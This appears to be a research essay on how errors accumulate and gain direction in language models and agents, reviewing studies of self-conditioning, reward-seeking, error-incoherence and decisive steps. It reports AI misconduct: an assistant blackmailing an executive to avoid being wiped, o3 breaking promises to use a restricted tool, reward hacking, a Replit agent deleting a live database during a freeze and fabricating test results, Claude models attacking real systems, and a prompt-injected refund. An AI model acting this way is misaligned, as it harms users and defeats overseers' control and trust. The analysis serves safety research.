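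Length alone caused few errors in models with more than 200 billion parameters, which were nearly perfect at turn 100 when given a correct history. But they still made more mistakes when their history contained mistakes. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They suggest that it comes from training models to produce the most likely continuation of a text, since a history full of wrong answers is likely to continue with more of them.

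Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, did not show this effect. The accuracy of Qwen3 models with reasoning turned on stayed about the same at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models toward correct answers instead of likely continuations. Another explanation they offer is that the setup removed the reasoning from earlier turns, and the models did not refer back to their earlier answers when reasoning about a new one.

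In a further test, Gemma 3 12B, a model without this kind of reasoning, performed much better when it could see only the most recent turns, which supports the second explanation. Telling models to recheck their totals was less reliable than limiting what they could see, partly because they made new mistakes while checking. If the first explanation is also right, self-conditioning should be strongest in models trained only to imitate and weaker in products that developers have trained on rewards.

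Other studies suggest that the effect extends beyond adding numbers. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) tests models on math problems that a user reveals piece by piece. Performance partly recovered when the researchers removed the model's earlier replies from the conversation. In one case, a detail the model had invented in an early reply led to a wrong final answer several turns later. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) uses GPT-4o to classify why final answers in long conversations were wrong, and attributes 70% to 90% of the errors to the model's earlier replies.

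In the reasoning puzzles of *TurnBench-MS* (2025), a wrong conclusion was followed by another about 65% to 70% of the time, and the rate approached 100% by the fifth round. These figures are weaker evidence that one mistake causes another than results from experiments that plant mistakes or remove earlier replies, because a difficult puzzle can produce several wrong conclusions for the same underlying reason.

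*World Model Science* (2026) reports that language-model agents' errors on longer tasks are correlated over time, and that the largest cascade grew from a size of 7 to 490 as the runs became longer. A distribution with an upper cutoff fitted the cascade sizes better than one without. The errors were therefore not independent, but they did not cascade indefinitely.

### Mistakes that nobody repairs

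A mistake can do lasting damage even if it doesn't lead to others. *ReflectPO* (2026) examines Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, on two sets of tasks that require using software tools over many turns. A second model judged which steps were mistakes. Mistakes appeared in 79% of runs on one set and 96% on the other. Qwen3-8B later corrected only about 19% of its mistakes, and it corrected every mistake in only 14% of the runs that had any.

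*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) separates new mistakes from the consequences of earlier ones. When agents noticed a mistake, it was usually because the software had displayed an error message. Without such a sign, they caught the mistake in only about one run in seven. In 84.1% of failed runs on software engineering and computer-use tasks, the last step looked correct on its own. The paper concludes that the main danger in long tasks is an early mistake that goes uncorrected, rather than a rising rate of mistakes.

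This limits which mistakes reasoning can be expected to fix. In Sinha and colleagues' test, a reasoning model could add the next number correctly while its running total remained wrong. An email assistant could handle every new message well and still send each month's payment to the wrong account because it saved the number incorrectly in January. In Ross and colleagues' theory, such a mistake has a large u, and the total damage grows with the length of the run.

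Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in records of failed agent runs that other researchers had annotated. They estimate that about 20% of failures on GAIA, a set of general assistant tasks, resembled it. The figures were 33% for WebShop, a simulated online store, and 48% for ALFWorld, a simulated household. They warn that it is hard to judge objectively which steps in these tasks are correct. In one WebShop run, the agent followed a clear pattern that achieved nothing, repeatedly rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results.

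Self-conditioning could be more dangerous if a model's history affected which kind of person it imitated. Suppose its training text comes from many clerks, and one in 10,000 is a fraudster who always completes the five-stage plan. The others complete stages only by accident, at the rates for independent deviations. Once a clerk has completed the first stage, the chance that the clerk is a fraudster is about 1%. After the second stage it is about two in three, and after the third more than 99%.

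A perfect predictor of these clerks would therefore probably continue the plan once it had completed two stages. The later stages would involve no per-step deviation, because most clerks with the same history did continue. So a 50% chance of continuation could be realistic for a model that learns from many people, though not for one that learns only from a single honest clerk. The experiments on sums and software tools do not test this, because they count failures at a task, not steps in a harmful plan.

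### A pattern that is cheap to keep up

An earlier result comes closer to testing whether a pattern of behavior can sustain itself. It concerns the switch to reward-seeking after an unprecedented event, which Cohen and colleagues describe in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*. Their Theorem 1 shows that a product can make this switch, and earn close to the maximum reward, while its total divergence from the ideal imitator is at most

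$$\big(K(U)+K(E)+K(c)+d\big)\ln 2\ \text{nats}.$$

Here K is the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies something. U is the measure of reward, E is the unprecedented event, and c sets how much reward the product aims for. The constant d accounts for the short program that combines these parts.

The formula includes neither the length of the run after the switch nor the demonstrator's character. The product can copy the imitator exactly until the event occurs. By the chain rule, this copying adds no divergence, so the full permitted amount remains available for the switch.

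The event can be as trivial as reaching a certain step. Step 1,000,000 is new when the product reaches it, and it takes fewer bits to describe than step 837,412. More training data helps very little because there are always such events still to come.

Cohen and colleagues then looked for similar behavior in Mixtral, a language model with open weights. They set up conversations between a teacher and a student, with the original Mixtral writing the student's lines. A modified version wrote the teacher's lines and was trained by reinforcement learning, which rewarded it when a separate program rated the student's replies as positive. Each conversation was 256 tokens long. They limited the teacher's total divergence from the original Mixtral to 10 nats in some training runs and 20 in others.

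With 20 nats of permitted divergence from the original Mixtral, the teacher learned to give empty replies. The student then did the same, and the rating program gave each empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. Because empty replies are short, many fit into one conversation. The teacher used much of its permitted divergence on the first few. After that, the original Mixtral also predicted more empty replies, so continuing the pattern added very little divergence. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more replies, and this change too added divergence essentially only once.

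With a limit of 10 nats, the teacher could not make the change in spacing or guarantee that the student's replies would be empty. It still used almost all of the 10 nats to push the student toward empty replies, with moderate success.

Ten nats are enough to guarantee an event that the original model would produce in about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations contains a teacher who repeatedly says nothing in reply to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you." They infer that the silent teacher was probably further from the human text Mixtral was trained on than from Mixtral itself.

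They also trained the teacher on conversations of 512 tokens with the same limits on total divergence. This halved the average divergence allowed per token, from 0.078 to 0.039 nats with the larger limit. Even so, empty replies were about as frequent as before with the 10-nat limit and more frequent with the 20-nat limit, because a larger part of the conversation came after the switch.

The experiment was small, with three training runs at the 20-nat limit and four at the 10-nat limit. Cohen and colleagues discarded one of the 10-nat runs because the teacher had not learned to earn much reward. In comparisons of conversations, GPT-3.5-turbo rated the original Mixtral's teaching better than the 20-nat teacher's 88.7% of the time and better than the 10-nat teacher's 84.7% of the time. The trained models taught badly, but their behavior was not dangerous.

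Silence is also an unusually easy pattern to maintain, since every step repeats the last. A fraud requires a different act at each stage, and those acts may be much less predictable to the model. Silence would be simple whatever the reward was, and Cohen and colleagues note that the experiment did not confirm the part of their theory in which policies are simple because they earn nearly the maximum reward.

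The teacher learned to make the switch through reinforcement learning. A limit of 20 nats allows training to make a behavior certain even if the original model would produce it in only about one in 500 million conversations. The experiment is therefore evidence that a coherent pattern can continue with little further deviation once it has begun, but not that random errors would begin one. It makes a high chance of continuing more plausible in the five-stage example, but the 1% chance of completing the first stage by accident remains an assumption.

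## Whether the errors of real models share a direction

An imitator is much more likely to complete the five-stage plan by accident if its deviations tend toward the acts the plan needs. The study by Hägele and colleagues gives some evidence on whether real models' errors have such a tendency, though it measures something narrower than direction.

### What the study measures

Hägele and colleagues usually run each task 30 times and calculate error-incoherence from the bias and variance of the results:

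$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance},\qquad \text{error-incoherence}=\frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}.$$

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one, and variance is how much separate attempts scatter around that average. Error-incoherence ranges from 0, when every attempt fails the same way, to 1, when the average is correct and all the error comes from variance.

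On software tasks, the study records whether the model's code passes each of several automatic tests. If a test fails in a share e of the attempts, the squared bias is e² and the variance is e(1 − e), so the error-incoherence for a single test is its pass rate. Over several tests, error-incoherence depends on how the failures are spread among them. With two tests, it is 0 if one always fails and the other never does, but 50% if each fails half the time, even though the average score is the same.

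This measure compares a model's answers with the correct ones, so an imitator that repeats a common human misconception has a large bias even if it matches its demonstrators exactly and therefore has no per-step deviation.

### Longer reasoning and larger models

The study used reasoning models from mid-2025: Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. The models fixed real software problems (SWE-bench) and answered multiple-choice questions in science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU), as well as questions about safety, such as whether they would accept being disconnected. In one example, which the researchers picked for its high variance, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers about disconnection on almost every attempt.

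Error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions. Harder questions take longer, so Hägele and colleagues also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts longer than the median had much higher error-incoherence than shorter ones, although both groups were about equally accurate.

The LessWrong post *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation, that a long chain of reasoning can plausibly justify more of the available answers than a short one can. This would be a property of the questions, not the models. The correlation would still help predict how longer runs fail, but it would not show that thinking longer makes a model less consistent.

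Settings that allow more reasoning slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. Averaging several attempts had a clearer effect. With o4-mini on GPQA, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of attempts averaged, so averaging 32 removed about 97% of it, while the bias stayed the same. Agents can rarely use this method, because they can't average actions they have already taken, such as sending a payment.

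The effect of model size depended on question difficulty. Hägele and colleagues sorted the MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them. Larger models had lower error-incoherence on the easy questions. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. Larger models made fewer errors on both sets, but on the hard questions their variance fell more slowly than their bias.

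### An imitator of an optimizer

In one experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks purely to imitate a hand-written program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function of four variables. They recorded 20,000 runs of the program, each 4,096 steps long, and trained networks with 47,000 to 5 million parameters to predict the next step as a string of digits. Each network then ran on its own predictions for 2,048 steps from 4,096 starting points.

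Error-incoherence rose as the runs went on, and bias fell much faster than variance as the networks got larger. Hägele and colleagues infer that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably. The demonstrator they were trained to copy had a single fixed goal, so a faulty copy could easily have headed for the same wrong point every time. Larger networks made this kind of consistent error less than smaller ones did.

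The result is weaker evidence about motives than it may seem. In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, RobertM (2026) objects that the small networks lost the path and stalled, so their bias came from a lack of ability and not from a tendency to seek a different goal. The networks also always chose their most probable token, so the variance is between starting points, not between repeated attempts from the same one.

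### The dispute over consistency

Hägele and colleagues conclude in their summary that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of goals nobody trained for. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the plant melts down.

RobertM argues that Hägele et al. overstate the effect of size, because in most of the experiments larger models were at least as consistent as smaller ones. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author, replied that two of the three kinds of evidence show error-incoherence rising with intelligence. These are the optimizer experiment and a survey of 15 people, some of whom ranked animals, people, organizations and AI models by intelligence while others ranked them by coherence. Opinions about how coherent a company is are weak evidence about language models, and the language-model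 results alone are mixed.

RobertM's main objection is to the measure itself. He imagines a model with a variance of 1e-3 and a bias of 1e-6, which would score as almost entirely incoherent, and asks why that should reassure anyone that it won't coherently pursue goals contrary to his interests. Sohl-Dickstein answered that this would be a much better position to be in, because any goal the model pursued without being trained for it would vary across instances and over time. He made an exception for models that developers had directly trained toward a harmful goal.

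David Johnston, who commented on the post, gave a reason to agree with Sohl-Dickstein. A very capable system with the wrong goal would usually know the best action for that goal and take it every time, so its failures would repeat. Scattered failures are therefore some evidence against such a system. Another commenter pointed out that the best strategy is sometimes to randomize, as in games where a predictable player loses, so a system could vary its actions and still pursue a single goal.

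A member of the research team conceded in the comments that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name for what they measured. The team had not studied whether errors within a single transcript are correlated, which is the kind of coherence at issue in the email case. An assistant that picked a different fraudster each week and worked for him all week would look scattered across runs, even though each run was coherent. Sohl-Dickstein's claim about consistency over time rests on the finding about length, which also compares separate attempts. Another post, *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, argues that the measure mixes at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies.

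### A small bias over many steps

Error-incoherence is a ratio, so a high value does not rule out a large bias. Suppose one model has a total error of 0.001 and an error-incoherence of 10%, and another has a total error of 0.5 and an error-incoherence of 90%. The first has a bias of 0.03, while the second has a larger bias of 0.22 despite its higher error-incoherence.

A high error-incoherence also does not mean that the errors differ from one another. Suppose the assistant pays the right account 99 times in 100 and otherwise always pays the same fraudster. If the score records only whether each payment was right, error-incoherence is 99%, the same as if every wrong payment went to a different stranger.

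The table uses RobertM's numbers to show how errors add up. It treats the error at each step as an overpayment in euros, with a variance of 0.001, which is a typical scatter of about 3 cents. His 1e-6 could be the bias or its square, so the table gives results for both. It assumes that the scatter is independent between payments.

| Payments | Typical scatter of the total | Total bias if 1e-6 is the squared bias | Total bias if 1e-6 is the bias |
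|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €0.03 | €0.001 | €0.000001 |
| 1,000 | €1 | €1 | €0.001 |
| 100,000 | €10 | €100 | €0.10 |
| 1 billion | €1,000 | €1 million | €1,000 |

The bias of the total grows in proportion to the number of payments, while the scatter grows only with the square root of that number. The two become equal after 1,000 payments on the first reading and after a billion on the second. On the first reading, variance makes up 99.9% of the error in one payment but only 1% of the error in the total for 100,000 payments.

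The assistant that trusted suppliers 52.5% of the time, and so had a 50% chance of causing a serious loss, is a more dangerous case. If each decision to trust counts as +1, each decision to investigate counts as −1, and an even balance is correct, variance makes up 99.75% of the error at a single decision but about 4% of the error in the total for 10,000 decisions.

These calculations don't apply to every task. A long chain of reasoning usually ends in one answer, and an early mistake can lead to almost any answer, which may be why the study found more scatter in longer runs. If each run has its own random bias that stays the same at every step, the scatter between runs grows in proportion to the number of steps, as does the effect of the average bias, so a small average bias never outgrows the scatter. Sohl-Dickstein's reply is therefore more convincing for tasks with a single final answer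 than for harms that build up from many small choices.

### Directions that come from rewards

Hägele and colleagues further divide bias into the model's failure to meet its training objective and the gap between that objective and what the developers wanted. They worry that the second part will dominate as models become more capable, because better training removes the first part and the variance but does not correct a mistake in the objective. They therefore think developers should worry relatively more about reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended.

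Training on rewards can also create a lean that the reward never mentions. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. For a trait that can be read from a model's replies, one training update changes the average level T of the trait by

$$\Delta T=\mathrm{Cov}(\omega,s),$$

where s is the strength of the trait in a reply and ω is the reply's new probability divided by its old one. Suppose half of a model's replies agree with the user, and an update makes those replies 10% more likely and the others 10% less likely. The covariance is 0.05, so agreement rises from 50% to 55%, whatever the reason for the update.

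To test this, Soubki and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small language model, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included another person's suggested answer. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct, but following a suggestion that is right half the time is better than guessing among four options. Models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong suggestion in later tests, so their errors shared a direction. Similarly, if a firm rewarded its email assistant for closing invoices quickly, and trusting suppliers closed them sooner, training could push every such decision toward trust.

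Soubki and colleagues propose this mechanism as one explanation of emergent misalignment, in which narrow training produces broad misbehavior. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) and Wang and colleagues (2025) found that training models on open reward hacking increased misaligned behavior on unrelated prompts. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) cites research suggesting that reward hacking could spread to deception and the sabotage of research. If errors were independent, learning to cheat on one kind of task would not affect conduct elsewhere.

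### Siding with the grader

A single rule, such as "do whatever earns the reward", could also push choices in very different situations in the same direction. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested for such a rule in saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run without safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented articles and textbooks in which the grader, the automatic process that scores a model's work, rewards finishing tasks by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. They trained a second copy on documents with these preferences reversed. Any difference in behavior between the copies shows how far the model follows what it believes the grader rewards.

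In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then needed that tool to finish the task. The table shows the results from the full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. Each number is based on about 300 trials.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
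| Early in reinforcement learning | 40% | 24% |
| Late in reinforcement learning | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Across 14 coding tests, the later versions also sided with the grader more often on harmless matters of style, such as which quotation marks to use, though the strength of the trend varied between tests. Their preferences between other authorities, such as users and the company's leadership, changed comparatively little.

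Højmark and colleagues checked the method on two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained to reward-hack. The version based on gpt-oss-120b shifted toward the grader by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. The version based on Kimi K2.5 shifted far less.

vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate the effect on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on automatically checkable tasks, and did not find it. The variety of the training might matter. *Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to argue that more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, even if it is rare at the start. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces a framework for measuring which training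 pressures make a trait more common. Such measurements could help explain why o3 and Olmo differ.

The effects of reward-seeking may also add up less across copies than those of a shared plan would. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* points out that a reward-seeker pursues only the reward for its current actions, so separate instances generally have no common goal. But copies can err in the same direction without one. If thousands of firms used an assistant that had learned to trust suppliers, the firms' losses would still add up.

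Little of this evidence concerns imitation alone. Even the early version of o3 had received some reinforcement learning, so its 16-point gap cannot be attributed to imitation. Soubki and colleagues also trained their model on rewards. The optimizer experiment does isolate imitation, and its larger networks' errors were mostly scatter, but even those networks were tiny and their task was numerical. The case that a pure imitator of people would make errors in a shared direction still rests mainly on theoretical arguments, such as Krueger's about an imperfectly copied planner.

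### Testing for a direction

A more direct test would start by running the imitator many times from the same point in the same history and comparing how often it takes each action with how often the demonstrator does. Doing this at a single point shows only whether an error repeats, and a repeated error may be harmless. In the trust example, even an imitator whose leans vary randomly in direction from one decision to the next would show the same lean each time a given decision was rerun.

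The tester therefore has to repeat the comparison at many points and ask whether the actions the imitator takes too often are the ones that bring a particular outcome closer. The performance difference identity supplies the quantity to measure. If the demonstrator gives some probability to every action the imitator might take, each step's contribution to the added risk equals

$$\mathrm{Cov}_q\!\left(\frac{p}{q},\,H\right),$$

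where p and q are the imitator's and the demonstrator's probabilities, and H is the chance of harm after each action if the demonstrator then takes over. This has the same form as the Price equation, with progress toward harm as the trait. A clearly positive average across many situations would indicate directed deviation.

With thirty attempts at a single 50-50 choice, the estimated probability has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, which would hide a lean of 2.5 points. With thirty attempts at each of 500 such choices, the standard error of the average lean falls to about 0.4 points, so the same lean would be clear. Detecting a lean of 0.25 points as clearly would take a hundred times as many attempts. These figures assume that the tester knows the demonstrator's probabilities and which action is riskier. Both are easier to obtain if the demonstrator is another program, as in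 Foster and colleagues' experiments. The tester can then find the riskier action by letting the program continue from each one and counting how often harm follows.

The tester should choose the outcome in advance. Among 1,000 possible outcomes, about 50 would seem to correlate with an imitator's deviations by chance at the usual 5% threshold, so a pattern found afterward needs confirmation on new runs.

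A second test would block the harmful outcome partway through and check whether the assistant still brings it about. For example, a manager could correct the supplier's account number halfway through a fraud, and the tester could rerun the assistant many times from that point. If it usually goes on to pay the correct account, the earlier steps were probably an accident. If the money still tends to reach the fraudster, sometimes through a new invoice and sometimes through a changed address, the assistant's different actions share a direction, which can't be detected by comparing the actions alone.

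To tell whether a lean comes from imitation or reinforcement learning, developers could run both tests in the same situations on the base model and on versions saved throughout later training. A lean already present in the base model would come from imitation or its data. If a lean appeared during reinforcement learning, the contrasting documents could show whether it depends on the model's beliefs about the grader or is a fixed habit that the rewards happened to strengthen.

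Models may also recognize such tests. Højmark and colleagues describe a case where GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between a grader and a user as a test and wrote the code the user would prefer. RobertM warns that a deceptive system could look friendly but incoherent while researchers measure it. Testers could reduce this problem by starting their reruns from records of real use instead of invented scenarios.

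## How often a single step decides the outcome

Rerunning a model from different points in a finished run can show whether a single step decided the outcome. The tester cuts the run after each step, lets the model complete it many times from there, and records the share of completions that reach the same outcome. If one step was decisive, that share jumps between the cut before it and the cut after it.

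Suppose the email assistant pays a forged invoice and the firm loses the money. The table gives the chance of that loss before and after each of the assistant's steps, based on 200 reruns at each point.

| Assistant's step | Chance of loss before | Chance of loss after |
|---|---|---|
| Logs the invoice | 2% | 2% |
| Notes that the supplier has probably changed banks | 2% | 6% |
| Saves the new account number without calling | 6% | 71% |
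| Schedules the payment | 71% | 74% |
| Releases the payment | 74% | 97% |
| Sends the supplier a confirmation | 97% | 97% |

Saving the account number was the decisive step, raising the chance by 65 percentage points. Releasing the payment added only 23, though an investigator would probably blame that step. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a customer-support agent receives a message telling it to ignore its rules and issue a refund. When the agent issues the refund, it is carrying out a decision it made one step earlier. Reading the record is a poor way to find such decisions. On a benchmark of failed runs, the best method identified the right step only about 14% of the time.

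*Who Broke the System?* (2026) defines the decisive step of a failed run as the earliest one where substituting the ideal action turns failure into success. This definition works if reruns always end the same way. If they don't, the tester has to choose how much the substitution must raise the success rate for a step to count as decisive.

A large jump can occur at a step where the assistant deviated only slightly from the clerk, because she might have been almost as likely to save the number without calling.

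Large jumps are necessarily few. Before each step, the chance of the outcome is the average of the chances after every possible next step, weighted by how likely each one is. The changes therefore average zero, and their squares add up, on average, to p(1 − p), where p is the chance at the start of the run. This limits how many steps can move the chance by g or more:

$$\text{average number of such steps}\le\frac{p(1-p)}{g^2}.$$

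If an outcome starts with a 50% chance, a run contains on average at most 6.25 steps that move that chance by 20 percentage points or more, whether it has 100 steps or 100,000. Finding that only a few steps matter a great deal is therefore unsurprising. A run may also have no steps that large. The assistant that trusted suppliers 52.5% of the time had a 50% chance of causing a serious loss over a year of 10,000 decisions, but in more than 98% of such years no single decision would move that chance by 20 points.

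### Tokens that decide an answer

The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), on a language model from Microsoft, introduced a version of this method called pivotal token search. The developers wanted to find the tokens that a correct answer depended on, so they could train Phi-4 to choose better ones. In their example, GPT-4o attempts a math problem that it solves 31% of the time. They ran 529 completions after each token and marked every token that changed the chance of success by at least 20 percentage points. One was the word "negative", which made success likely and which GPT-4o had a 31% chance of choosing. A later token, with a probability of 12%, lowered the chance of success again. Many other tokens were much less probable than "negative" but were not pivotal.

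Rerunning the model after every token takes a lot of compute, so the search splits an answer into segments and looks inside a segment only if the chance of success differs enough between its two ends. It can therefore miss two large jumps that cancel out within a segment. The developers kept only questions that the model answered correctly 20% to 80% of the time, because pivotal tokens are rare on very easy or very hard ones. Under the limit above, a question with a 1% starting chance of success has on average at most one 20-point jump in every four runs.

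Pivotal tokens often weren't mistakes. Two ways of rearranging an equation may be equally valid, but the model may be more likely to reach the right answer from one of them.

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, looked for important tokens by measuring how unpredictable each choice was (its entropy). About half the choices had an entropy below 0.01, and only a fifth were above 0.672, in more than a million tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote on competition math problems. The most uncertain choices often produced words such as "however" or "suppose", where the reasoning could change direction.

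Wang and colleagues restricted reinforcement learning to the most uncertain fifth of tokens. Qwen3-8B did about as well as it did with training on all tokens, and the larger Qwen3-32B scored 11 points higher on one set of problems and almost 8 points higher on another. Training only on the other four-fifths made performance much worse.

However, the uncertainty of a step is only a rough guide to its influence on the outcome. The clerk may be equally likely to write "Kind regards" or "Best wishes", but no payment depends on which she picks. If she holds a suspicious invoice 99% of the time, that choice has an entropy of only 0.056, far below the cutoff for the top fifth, even though a great deal of money may depend on it.

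### Swapping choices between two models

A more direct test replaces some of one model's choices with another's. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, 2026) compares a base model, Qwen2.5-32B, with two versions that had received reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. One version, SimpleRL, gave almost the same next-token probabilities as the base model at more than 98% of positions, and the other, DAPO, did so at more than 83%.

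The researchers then had one model write an answer, but replaced its next token with the other model's wherever the two diverged strongly, up to a set limit. The table shows the results on problems from a 2024 mathematics competition.

| Main writer | Source of replacements | Tokens replaced per answer | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | SimpleRL | 38 (3.9%) | 8% | over 25% |
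| SimpleRL | Base model | 29 (5%) | 26% | under 8.3% |
| Base model | DAPO | 280 (7.8%) | 8% | over 44% |
| DAPO | Base model | 173 (10.1%) | 45% | under 8.5% |

A small share of tokens accounts for nearly all of the difference in accuracy. Most of the base model's replacements looked reasonable, yet they still derailed the reasoning. Accuracy changed smoothly as the number of replacements grew, which the researchers take as evidence that the gains are spread over several decisions. But average accuracy could also change smoothly if each answer had a single decisive token whose position varied between answers.

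The researchers also tested a version of the base model trained to imitate target texts. It diverged from the base model at far more positions than the DAPO version did. The deviations of a model trained by imitation may therefore be less concentrated than the reinforcement learning experiments suggest.

Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Critical Step Optimization for LLM Agents*, applied a similar idea to an agent that searches the web and uses software tools. At each step of its failed runs, they had a stronger model propose five alternative actions, then let the original agent continue from the promising ones. If the agent then succeeded, they counted the step as critical. Training on these steps, about 16% of the total, raised the agent's score on a set of research questions from 35.9% to 49.5%.

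The test may count too many steps as critical. If the agent would succeed 30% of the time from a given point whatever it did next, five reruns would produce at least one success 83% of the time. The improvement after training suggests that many of the steps mattered, but it doesn't show how many failures depended on a single step.

### Resampling a decision to blackmail

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, used resampling to study harmful behavior. In their main scenario, an AI assistant at a fictional firm learns from company emails that an executive plans to wipe it that afternoon and that he is having an affair. For each of four reasoning models, they collected 20 reasoning traces that ended in blackmail and ran 100 continuations for each sentence.

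After a sentence was removed, the model often wrote the same idea again a few sentences later. Macar and colleagues therefore resampled until the idea stayed out of the reasoning, and then compared the outcomes. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four attempts, and removing them hardly changed the outcomes, with a KL divergence of only 0.001 to 0.003. For a yes-or-no outcome with even odds, that is a shift of about 2 to 4 percentage points. Sentences in which the model formed a plan, such as threatening to expose the affair, had larger effects.

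An investigator reading the reasoning might have picked the most alarming sentence about survival as the decisive step, and would probably have been wrong. Every sampled piece of reasoning ended in blackmail, so the experiment can't show how often a model reaches such a step. Macar and colleagues also caution that the written reasoning may not reflect everything that happens inside the model.

In their second experiment, a hint's influence on the answer was spread over many steps. They gave DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions with a hint that favored a wrong answer, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is B. For 40 questions where the hint worked, they chose reasoning that never mentioned it. They then copied the first sentence of that reasoning, then the first two, and so on, into a prompt without the hint, and let the model finish 100 times from each point.

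The share of wrong answers matching the hint usually rose gradually with the number of sentences copied, and usually no single sentence accounted for the change. Across the whole set, the word "Wait", which often begins a correction, appeared 30% less often when the model had seen a hint. The deviation is directed, as in the trust example, because many slight changes favor the same answer. The hint supplied the direction, so the result doesn't show that imitation alone would supply one.

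### The first tokens of a reply

Safety training is another example of change at a few steps. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) compares base models such as Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with chat versions trained to refuse harmful requests. It gives both models the same request and partial reply, calculates the KL divergence between their next-token probabilities, and averages the result at each token position. Almost all of the difference is in the first few tokens, according to the summary of the finding in *ShallowDefend* (2026).

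*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) offers the explanation that the base model is already likely to continue refusing once a reply has begun as a refusal. This leaves little for safety training to change after the opening tokens, so most of the training signal falls on them.

Averaged over a long reply, such a change would look tiny, which supports Cohen and colleagues' advice to watch total divergence instead.

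The pattern depends on the training method. *SAVeR²* (2026) trains models to reason about safety before answering, and their divergence from the base model stays high throughout replies to safety questions. *ShallowDefend* compares the safety-trained and untrained versions of its own system and finds that divergence peaks near a later token where the model commits to a decision. In all these cases, developers deliberately trained the models toward a particular behavior. The results show that a few changed steps can redirect a reply, but not that an imitator's accidental errors would fall on those steps.

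### From wrong answers to harm

Most of these studies measure whether a model solves a problem. The resampling method and the limit on large jumps apply equally to harm, but the frequencies don't. Almost any serious error in a calculation produces a wrong answer, while most errors in an email cause confusion at worst. How often a single token makes a correct solution wrong is therefore weak evidence of how often one would make a harmless run fraudulent.

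Rare harms are also harder to measure. The Phi-4 developers chose questions with middling odds, but a developer worried about fraud may care about a one-in-a-million outcome. Five hundred reruns from the start would almost certainly find no case. Testers can instead take a run in which the harm happened and rerun it from earlier and earlier steps until the harm stops appearing.

Measuring effects in percentage points can understate the importance of early steps. Suppose one step raises the chance of fraud from one in a million to one in a thousand, and a later step makes it certain. Each step multiplies the chance by 1,000, but the first adds less than 0.1 percentage points and the second adds 99.9. A test that counts only large percentage-point increases would miss the first step, even though the fraud would have been a thousand times less likely without it.

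### A deleted database

In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted a live database during a freeze on changes (Nolan, 2025, *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database*). The investor Jason Lemkin had spent nine days building an application with the agent. By the eighth day, according to Tom's Hardware, he had already complained of unauthorized changes, overwritten code and invented data. According to the AI Incident Database's *Replit* page, the agent also fabricated test results and had been told repeatedly to change nothing.

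A single act, deleting the database, caused the loss. There were many earlier lapses, but none of the accounts shows that they led to the deletion. Inventing data, for example, does not obviously lead to deleting a database. The earlier lapses and the deletion might still have a common cause, such as a weak tendency to follow instructions. Nobody has published reruns of the session, so it isn't clear whether the deletion was a rare accident or had been likely for days.

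A further error could have made the damage permanent. The Stack reports that Lemkin seemed to believe the agent's claim that it could not reverse the deletion, although Replit's documentation described a way to restore earlier versions. Replit recovered the data, according to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*.

### Models that treated the internet as an exercise

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers seven runs in which Claude models attacked real systems during security tests, and includes reruns from key points in three of them. Each model had to find secret text on a fictional target's machine. The instructions ruled out internet access, but a configuration error had left it available.

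Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) treated the first cases as closer to operational failures. The September assessment found that the models had also interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and had taken reckless actions to complete their tasks.

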